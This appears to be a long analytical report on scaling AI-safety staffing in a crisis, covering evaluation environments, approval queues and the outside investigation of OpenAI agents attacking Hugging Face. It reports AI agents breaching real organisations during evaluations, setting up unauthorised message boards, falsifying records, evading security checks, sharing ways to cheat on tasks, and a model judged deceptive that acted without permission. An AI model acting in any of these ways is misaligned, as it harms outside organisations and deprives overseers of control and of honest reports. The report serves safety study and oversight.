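A broken test environment can stop every project that uses it, especially when the fault lets a model reach real computers, whereas a broken task spoils only the results for that task.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. A week later it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its end-of-August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's safety researchers faced a similar wait for secure environments after the Hugging Face attack.

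A halt like this wastes more work when the surge is larger. If an environment is out of use for ten working days, ten researchers who share it lose up to 100 days of work, and 60 researchers after a surge lose up to 600. Only the few engineers who know the environment can repair it, and the newcomers may slow them down by asking when it will be ready.

Continuing without the repair would be worse, because more people running more tests in a leaky environment would give a dangerous model more chances to escape. A surge plan can limit the loss by keeping a second environment with a different design and a list of work that needs no environment, such as reading old transcripts or writing new tasks. Newcomers could move to that work on the first day of a halt.

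### Software that newcomers can share

Every evaluator needs software that calls the model, carries out its commands inside the test environment, runs the scoring program and records each run. METR built its own, called Vivaria, in 2023. For the January version of the suite, it switched to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Many organisations use Inspect, so a recruit from one of them can probably start work at another without learning a new system, and the organisations can exchange tasks without rewriting them.

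METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and reports that at least one government unit uses it. Hawk matters most for small organisations joining a surge, which might know how to write good tests but have nobody who can keep a thousand agents running at once. METR needs people with that skill too, and this year it hired some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time.

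A team should not change its evaluation software during a crisis, because the change is a project in itself. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. Most results were close, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them better. METR then recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in its original series, because some of the others were no longer available and some would have needed a different scaffold.

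Free software also doesn't include the tasks, which are the most valuable part of an evaluation. METR keeps many of its tasks private because a model that had seen them in training could score well without having the ability they test. For the same reason, when METR tests an open-source model, it looks for a hosting company that will keep no record of the data. An organisation that downloads Hawk during a crisis therefore still has to write its own tasks or get permission to use someone else's. A reserve could sign agreements for the use of tasks in advance, along with its agreements for model access.

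### What to build in advance

Of the inputs other than staff, tooling is probably the easiest to prepare before a crisis. Chips are expensive to hold in reserve, and access to an unreleased model depends on its developer. A team can build an environment, test its security and train people to use it at any time, working with public models and without any company's permission. It can also hire gradually for this work, which reduces the delays that Brooks's law predicts when people are added to a late project.

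Software such as Inspect should last for years with maintenance, but tasks go out of date quickly. If the best models can now complete 40-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, and that task length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 400 hours in a year. Tasks written a year before a crunch period would then be far too easy for the models in use, so a reserve needs a team that keeps writing harder ones. Timing a person on one 400-hour task would take ten working weeks, during which the task length models can handle would grow by more than 50%, so the team will have to give up measuring human times for the longest tasks.

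Some tooling work also has to wait for the developer. Nobody can connect a model before its interface exists, or test a company's internal monitoring system without access to it. OpenAI gave METR a guide to running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. A developer could send such a guide to every organisation in a reserve before a model is ready, which would take very little effort.

The ALERT proposal includes a yearly exercise of 7 to 14 days, about as long as one of METR's evaluations. Reservists could use it to practice every step of evaluating a newly released public model, from setting up the account to debating the suspicious runs. They would find broken tasks and missing permissions before a real surge.

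## Decisions that only a few people can make

A team with chips, accounts and working tools may still have to wait for approval. A staff surge increases the number of requests but usually not the number of people who can approve them. This problem is separate from the shortage of supervisors, because even a senior researcher who needs no training has to wait for approval.

### Who approves what

The table lists six approvals that safety work commonly needs. The Anthropic column is based mainly on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. The OpenAI column is based mainly on the company's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and its earlier framework documents.

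| Approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | No named approver, but the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the policy has enough resources | Senior managers, who turned down many of the Superalignment team's requests |
| Access to an unreleased model | Another employee approves temporary access to the weights (2024 plan) | Staff can use a model only after an alignment evaluation |
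| A risky experiment | No named approver for single experiments | Frontier training must run without live internet access |
| A change to training | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development decisions that turn on risk | Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues (September 2026 proposal) |
| Publication | The chief executive and the officer approve Risk Reports; the company also reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | The company removes confidential information |
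| Release | The chief executive and the officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and company leaders decide |

At Anthropic, most of these decisions therefore fall to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and these two then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts, receives reports of rule-breaking and settles unclear points in the policy. In an emergency, these duties would compete for the officer's time.

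If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. A company is most likely to make that argument in a close race, when it also has the least time for two more approvals.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the Safety Advisory Group as a team of internal safety leaders who review a model's safeguards. The group can recommend releasing the model or ask for more tests or stronger protections. A safety committee of the board oversees the process. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so these arrangements may change.

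At Google DeepMind, committees review and approve the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's rule, which assigns this to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The rule does not specify who approves a single experiment or a request for chips. It dates from 2025, so the committees may have changed.

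Companies are adding approvals even without a surge. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the alignment evaluation before internal use is "blocking", meaning work stops until the model passes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a review process before internal deployment. Earlier reviews can catch a dangerous model before it does harm, but they require more decisions from the same few people.

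### How a queue of approvals grows

Suppose that one approver can handle m requests a week on average, and that n requests arrive. If n is less than m, the average time from a request's arrival to its decision, in weeks, is

1/(m − n)

In a queue of this kind, a new request has on average n/(m − n) requests ahead of it. Each request, including the new one, takes 1/m of a week to decide, so the average total time is (n/(m − n) + 1)/m weeks, which simplifies to 1/(m − n).

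If an approver can decide m = 10 requests a week and n = 8 arrive, a request takes half a week on average. At n = 9 it takes a full week, so the delay doubles although the approver has only an eighth more work. At n = 9.5 it takes two weeks. At n = 12, two more requests arrive each week than the approver can decide, so the queue keeps growing. After 13 weeks, 26 requests are waiting, and the next one will wait 2.6 weeks.

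A moderate surge is enough to cause long waits for approval. If 40 researchers send 8 requests a week, 60 researchers will send 12. A project that needs four approvals in sequence would wait a total of two weeks with 40 researchers and four weeks with 45. Amdahl's law is too optimistic here because it treats waiting as a fixed step, when the wait grows as staff arrive.

The formula assumes a single approver, requests that arrive independently at random, and decision times that vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle, which doesn't happen in a short surge. At n = 9.5, a queue that starts empty takes many months to approach its two-week average, so the formula overstates the delay in the first weeks.

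The delay is also longer when requests arrive together. If twenty newcomers all ask for an account on the same Monday, they wait about a week on average, even if nobody else asks for anything that month. A committee that meets weekly adds about half a week before anyone looks at a request. Unusually complicated requests hold up the simple ones behind them, so the average delay depends on how much decision times vary. At n = 9, it would be 0.55 weeks if every decision took the same time and 2.35 weeks if the standard deviation of decision times were twice their mean.

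Incomplete requests also take up the approver's time. If she sends back one request in ten at n = 8, and staff resubmit them, the average time to a final decision doubles to one week. If she sends back one in five, she has no spare time and the queue never reaches a stable length. Newcomers who don't know the company's rules would probably have more requests sent back than existing staff.

The number m can also fall in a crisis, since approvers are usually senior people who help manage the emergency. If the approver in the example can handle only 8.5 requests a week, and requests still arrive at the original rate of 8 a week, each takes two weeks on average. That is four times as long as before, even with no new researchers.

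### A company that doubled its output of code

An approver with a long queue may look less closely at each request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of this, from ordinary software development.

A study by He and colleagues covered a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it merges. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI tools in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

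Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use accounts for only part of that rise. The preferred estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplies pull requests per developer by 1.46, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The review figures below are simple trends at one company.

| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
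|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of reviews with a human comment rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company's capacity for careful review grew only as fast as the number of reviewers, and approvals without comment and automated reviews covered the rest.

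Careful review also stayed slow. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The average across all pull requests does not show this, because more and more of them skipped careful review.

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to open a bug fix afterwards than a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and lighter review makes defects more likely to go unnoticed.

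In a staff surge, safety sign-off would probably become overloaded sooner than code review. Any engineer can review a colleague's code, so the number of reviewers could grow by half, whereas Anthropic has one Responsible Scaling Officer. A hasty sign-off would probably also do more harm than a hasty code review, because a developer can reverse a bad code change in minutes, but a company cannot take back a model's weights once thieves have copied them.

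The habit of looking less closely may well carry over to AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and reports that human review fell below 30% for contributors who run fleets of AI agents, compared with about 80% for changes without detectable AI use. If approvers of safety work respond to pressure in the same way, a surge may produce no visible queue, because they would sign on time but think less about each decision. A planner who measured only waiting time would then conclude that sign-off was not the limiting input.

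### Safety cases and a shelved model

Two decisions at OpenAI in September 2026 show that work can stop at an approval for reasons other than a shortage of approvers.

The first decision concerns safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would move the safety argument from release to the earlier stage of training.

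OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework to define them. It doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this, since they would have no settled standard to review against. The shortage is of evidence, such as how often monitoring catches a misbehaving model. Extra researchers could help produce it if they had the compute and model access to run the tests, but each finished case would add to the reviewers' work.

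By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed releases. It did not say how much of the delay came from writing the documents and how much from waiting for a decision.

Requiring this evidence was a policy choice, and companies facing similar risks have chosen differently. In August, OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

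The second decision was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

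In this case the reviewers had the evidence they needed, and it was unfavourable, so more approvers would at best have reached the same decision sooner. More alignment researchers might have helped, because OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

The case is weaker evidence of how the approval process works under pressure. The only account comes from the company, and the sacrifice was modest because the previous model was less than a month old. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A developer about to lose its lead might judge the same test results differently.

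The clearest sign of a queue comes from the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI reviewed its suspended workloads one by one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Reviewers may have dealt with the most valuable run first, or the small runs may still have lacked a safe environment. If the first explanation is right, a surge that relied on small experiments to save compute would depend on the kind of work that waits longest for approval.

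### Shortening the queue

A shorter queue is useful only if it does not let too many dangerous requests through. If a request has probability p of causing harm H, and a reviewer would stop a harmful request with probability q, review prevents pqH of harm on average. If waiting for review costs a team $50,000 in lost time and the reviewer catches half of the harmful requests, review is worthwhile when the expected harm, pH, is above $100,000. An experiment on a public model might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 million of harm, so its expected harm is $10 and review is not worthwhile. If giving an unreleased model internet access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 million and review is worthwhile.

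The invented figures leave out the safety risk of delay. In a crunch period, a test that waits two weeks for approval may finish after the release it should have stopped. A planner has to include that risk in the comparison.

If two equally fast approvers share a queue and either can sign, 12 requests a week take less than one working day each on average. With one approver, the queue would keep growing. Requiring both to sign removes this gain, because each must then handle all 12 requests, but it gives much better protection. If each approver independently misses 5% of dangerous requests, only 0.25% get past both. If either can sign, and people can take a refused request to the other approver, almost 10% get through. A company that adds approvers therefore needs a rule that a refusal from any one of them is final.

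**Delegation.** Team leaders could decide routine requests themselves. If 60% of the 12 weekly requests are routine, the approver sees only 4.8 a week and decides them in about a day. However, some dangerous requests may look routine. If one in 200 routine-looking requests hides a serious danger, and team leaders miss half of these, they approve about one dangerous request a year. That may be tolerable for experiments that a team can stop and undo, but not for moving model weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans, which are still published on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), require several people to authorise access to the weights.

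**Rules agreed in advance.** He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which code changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. A safety team could do the same for experiments. For example, it could let anyone run an open-weight model without asking, as long as the environment has no internet access and the run stays under a fixed amount of compute. Such a rule lets people make the decision calmly, and it can cover any number of newcomers without overloading anyone. It works badly for dangers that its writers did not foresee, which are likely in a crisis over a new kind of model. People may also split a large experiment into pieces that each stay under the limit.

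An approver could let low-risk work start without review and check a randomly chosen one in five requests afterwards. If a team breaks a rule ten times, the chance of catching it at least once is 89%. The chance of catching a single dangerous experiment is only 20%, and by then it has already run. Sampling therefore suits mistakes that people repeat and can correct, such as poor labels on transcripts, but offers little protection against a single irreversible mistake.

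AI reviewers are another possibility, but they have not removed the pressure on people in software development. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which drew on a survey and interviews with developers, suggests that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to check, and its results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. Using a model to approve experiments on itself or a closely related model is also risky because both may share the same fault.

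The easiest improvement may be better requests. A standard form, and a newcomer who knows it well and checks every request before it goes in, would reduce the number sent back and the variation in decision times. If this let the approver handle 12 requests a week instead of 10, and 9.5 arrived each week, the average time to a decision would fall from two weeks to 0.4 weeks.

A company needs to settle most of these changes before the emergency. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The policy sets a 30-day target for outside reviewers' comments but no deadline for the company's own two signatories. Anthropic could add a deadline now and choose a deputy for each signatory. The deputies could practise on past requests, which would show how often they decide differently from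 the signatories.

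## The outside investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It meant the AI agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. OpenAI was already working with the security firm CrowdStrike, and it then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved.

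The two organisations sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they had available on each visit and what they could not check. Readers can use it to follow a very small staff surge from start to finish and see what held it back.

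### Six weeks from disclosure to publication

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, thirteen days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. OpenAI had planned one visit of about two days but invited them back twice, mainly because the data it first supplied were incomplete.

| Dates | What the investigators had | What held them back |
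|---|---|---|
| 16–29 July | No access | No agreement with OpenAI |
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285 | Missing data, and little time with the data that arrived late |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with a rate limit 4.5 times as high | Missing data |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, with a rate limit ten times as high as in July | Too few people to check the analysis |
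| 19–26 August | A full draft | OpenAI's comments and redactions |

The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, compared with 13 weeks for METR's Frontier Risk Report. They spent only six of the 28 days on site and about ten waiting for OpenAI's comments on successive drafts, although OpenAI was also collecting more transcripts during the longest wait, from 7 to 12 August.

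### What the agreement allowed

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had raised in a public proposal the day before: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

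METR's proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was far more ambitious than the agreement.

| Input | METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board |
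| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Search it for similar incidents | Origins in training out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site, four weeks in all |

METR had also said that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, so the small scope was not necessarily a mistake. But the investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

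About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research prototype that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could therefore change one detail of the test and see whether the model still misbehaved. For questions of this kind, more staff could not make up for the lack of model access.

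### Finding out that data were missing

OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators did not know how much of the attack they were seeing. To check, in early August they drew 100 messages at random from the message board that the agents had set up without permission. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators' transcripts included the agents that had written three of those 15.

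A sample of 15 is very small, so finding three meant the true share could have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI found six of the same 15 with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and matched 25% of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the investigators had been studying roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

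On 3 August the investigators had already sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, offering to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the full set would take its staff a lot of time. After the 30% result, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. When the investigators repeated their test, they could trace 99 of 100 messages to agents in the set.

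With the new data, the three investigators could follow the agents' large joint projects from beginning to end, and they learned that agents had falsified some entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. Their account from a week earlier was less complete, which is good evidence that data were the limiting input at that point. The comparison isn't clean, because they also gained two more days and a higher rate limit.

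A surge team could run the same test on its first day with very little effort. If it can trace only a few of the randomly chosen events to its records, it should ask for more records before asking for more people.

### Rate limits, credits and filters

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators searched them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the early August visit and 400 million for the last visit.

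Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, one search through all 1,300 would use 6.5 billion tokens. The investigators ran twelve such searches, which would total 78 billion tokens. At the July rate limit, these would have taken about 32 hours, most of the final two-day visit. At 400 million tokens a minute, they would have taken a little over three hours, leaving time to read the results and search again.

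OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 in free credits to pay for this, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site. Few safety organisations could give every emergency recruit that much, and an outsider could not have bought the same service on ordinary terms. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber content at first interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then gave the investigators access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and they call this access crucial to their work.

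OpenAI had to decide on each of these changes. The investigators could ask for a higher limit or an unfiltered model, but a larger team could only have made the same requests.

### More analysis than three people could check

By the last visit, the investigators had most of the data and plenty of compute. Their AI agents, which often directed other agents, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues tried to check the findings by hand but had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

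The investigators made little use of several of the twelve searches. They had no time to read and incorporate much of the analysis from the searches on joint projects and on how the agents organised their teams. For agents evading automated security checks, they instead used examples from an earlier search of the 285 transcripts.

The investigators did catch some errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's dishonest action without making clear that it was dishonest. When they asked another analysis agent to review that case, it suggested that the third agent's account might have been too harsh.

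The choice of model made this worse, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on it. They saw no sign of deception in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed it.

By a rough calculation, the checking was far behind. Reading a thousand pages at three minutes a page takes 50 hours. Comparing each page with the transcripts would take 250 hours at 15 minutes a page. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, and these three also had to interview staff, plan searches and write.

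Some of the AI-assisted work was easy to check. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators and their agents built a method to estimate it from times scattered through the text. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of 12 seconds. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check. The test also showed that the estimates were less reliable where known times were sparse. The investigators had no known answers for whether an agent had acted deceptively, so a person had to read the passage and judge.

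In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the technology editor Albergotti (2026) treats the investigation as a test of the idea that people will have their own AI to counter a rogue AI, and concludes that the idea fell short. That seems too strong to me. Wijk and colleagues say that without AI help, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Their difficulty was that the AI agents produced claims faster than three people could verify them, and more people might have helped.

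### Thirty investigators instead of three

A team of thirty would not have entered OpenAI any sooner in July, because the agreement depended on OpenAI. In early August it would have studied the same incomplete transcripts. Without access to the main model, it could have answered only the same seven questions.

Thirty people could not have read the transcripts in place of the AI agents either. A transcript of 5 million tokens is about 3.75 million words, which takes 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If thirty people split 1,300 such transcripts, each would need more than five years of full-time reading.

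A larger team would also have had to share the rate limit of 400 million tokens a minute. Thirty people would have had about 13 million each, the same as each of the three had in July. The nine OpenAI researchers who answered questions were busy with the emergency, and a larger team would probably have asked for much more of their time.

Extra staff would have made more difference to the checking. Thirty people could have compared all thousand pages of the analysis with the transcripts in little more than eight hours each. One person could have checked a random tenth of the pages in about 25 hours, or two or three days, and gotten a rough error rate for the rest. Ten extra people who arrived in mid-August already familiar with the case would probably have helped more than thirty who arrived in July.

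A longer stay might have helped as much as a larger team. One METR employee and one from Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses. The task was different, so the results aren't comparable, but the two had time to follow up what they found.

Other newcomers could have worked without OpenAI's permission. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. According to The Next Web, they found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers, where OpenAI agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks. The incident happened in May and was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Ten such pairs could have searched different parts of the web at the same time, without accounts, chips or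 an agreement.

The investigation shows that a small team's limiting input can change within four weeks, from permission to data to human checking. It also shows that a developer can let outsiders see unredacted reasoning from an unreleased model within two weeks of a public incident. One case cannot show how often either happens, and here OpenAI cooperated under heavy public attention and had worked with METR before. Nobody tried the investigation with thirty people, so the likely effects of a larger team can only be estimated by calculation and judgement. The team was explaining records of past events, and a team running new experiments on a dangerous model might have run short of something else first, such as secure environments.

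### Who controlled the investigation

Critics objected mainly to the terms on which the investigators worked. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, only people with OpenAI's consent examined the incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also protect their intellectual property.

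The investigators disclose most of the facts behind these objections. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could redact any non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

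They nevertheless stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from omissions they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood, called the access to staff and transcripts an excellent precedent.

OpenAI also published its own findings on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, where it wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report (Fortune, 2026).

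OpenAI may have left the investigators' answers intact, as they say, and still kept important questions out, as critics complain. The German website is an example of this. The investigation did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, although several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI officials had known about the website for weeks without making it public. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

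A federal investigator with legal powers could probably have shortened the thirteen-day wait and asked about other incidents. But OpenAI's staff would still have needed time to assemble the transcripts, and the investigator would still have needed people to check what the AI agents wrote. A new agency might find those people harder to get than the documents, because the government hires and clears staff slowly.

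### Anthropic's product engineers

On 31 August, weeks after halting its external cyber evaluations, Anthropic announced that it was moving about 150 of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is about fifty times as many people as the Hugging Face investigation had.

These engineers faced few of the obstacles that held up the outsiders, because they were already employees and presumably knew much of the company's software. Much security work also consists of separate repairs that many people can make at once. But reliability work is partly about keeping products running, so not all of the 150 were adding to safety.

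There is little public evidence of how useful the reassigned staff were. Anthropic announced how many people it moved, but it does not appear to have published what they fixed, how long they took to become productive, or how much time experienced security staff spent helping them. The 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems cannot be credited to this group, and the company's later staff moves may include some of the same people. Managers who repeat a measure probably think it works, but they may also have had no better option, so repetition is weak evidence that it does.

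The most useful missing figure is how much review the new engineers' work required. If each of the 150 prepared four repairs a week and an experienced security engineer needed an hour to check each one, checking would take 600 hours a week, or full-time work for 15 people. If Anthropic could spare only ten, they would check 400 repairs a week and the backlog would grow by 200. A hundred newcomers would then have achieved as much as 150, and the other fifty could have stayed in their old jobs or learned to check repairs.

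## When AI agents supply the extra labor

In the Hugging Face investigation, AI agents did most of the reading and three people checked what they could. In a larger emergency, a safety team could also try to fill a staff shortage by starting more copies of an agent instead of recruiting people. Copies take minutes to start and need no clearance or training.

But agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a team with a fixed pool of chips must choose between more workers and more experiments for them to work on. In the production function, a human surge raises L without changing K, whereas an agent surge raises L and lowers K unless the team also gets more chips.

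By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on tokens, and a tenth of them spent more than $7,000, according to Gear Live (2026). At the earlier estimate of $2 per chip-hour, $600 would keep about 12 chips busy all day and $7,000 about 146. Seven researchers spending $7,000 a day would therefore use the whole 1,000-chip pool in the earlier example, leaving nothing for experiments. The actual number of chips is probably lower, since token prices usually cover more than hardware. The spending figures come from OpenAI itself and cover all kinds of research, not only safety.

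### Safety problems with a score

The most favourable evidence on agents as safety researchers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

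For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and submitted its code to a monitoring model that rejected forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and posted the result for the other four to read.

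The score measures how much of the gap to perfection a method closes. On one benchmark, it is

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A method that lifts a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero overall.

The agents found a working method for each of the ten problems. Each winning method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

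For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

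The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about $150 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of scoring them. The agents were therefore the main expense.

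Large experiments reverse the proportions, with compute costing more than agent labor. One 250-chip run lasting a week costs about $84,000, the same as 21,000 agent-hours at $4 each. A team that needs such runs could afford the agents and still have too few chips for the experiments the agents propose.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and 30 without one, and found no measurable difference in performance. People still had to choose what to measure. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes), its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem it closed 2% and −12%, so the method was fitted to one benchmark and made the model worse on another. The researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark by hand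 before accepting it.

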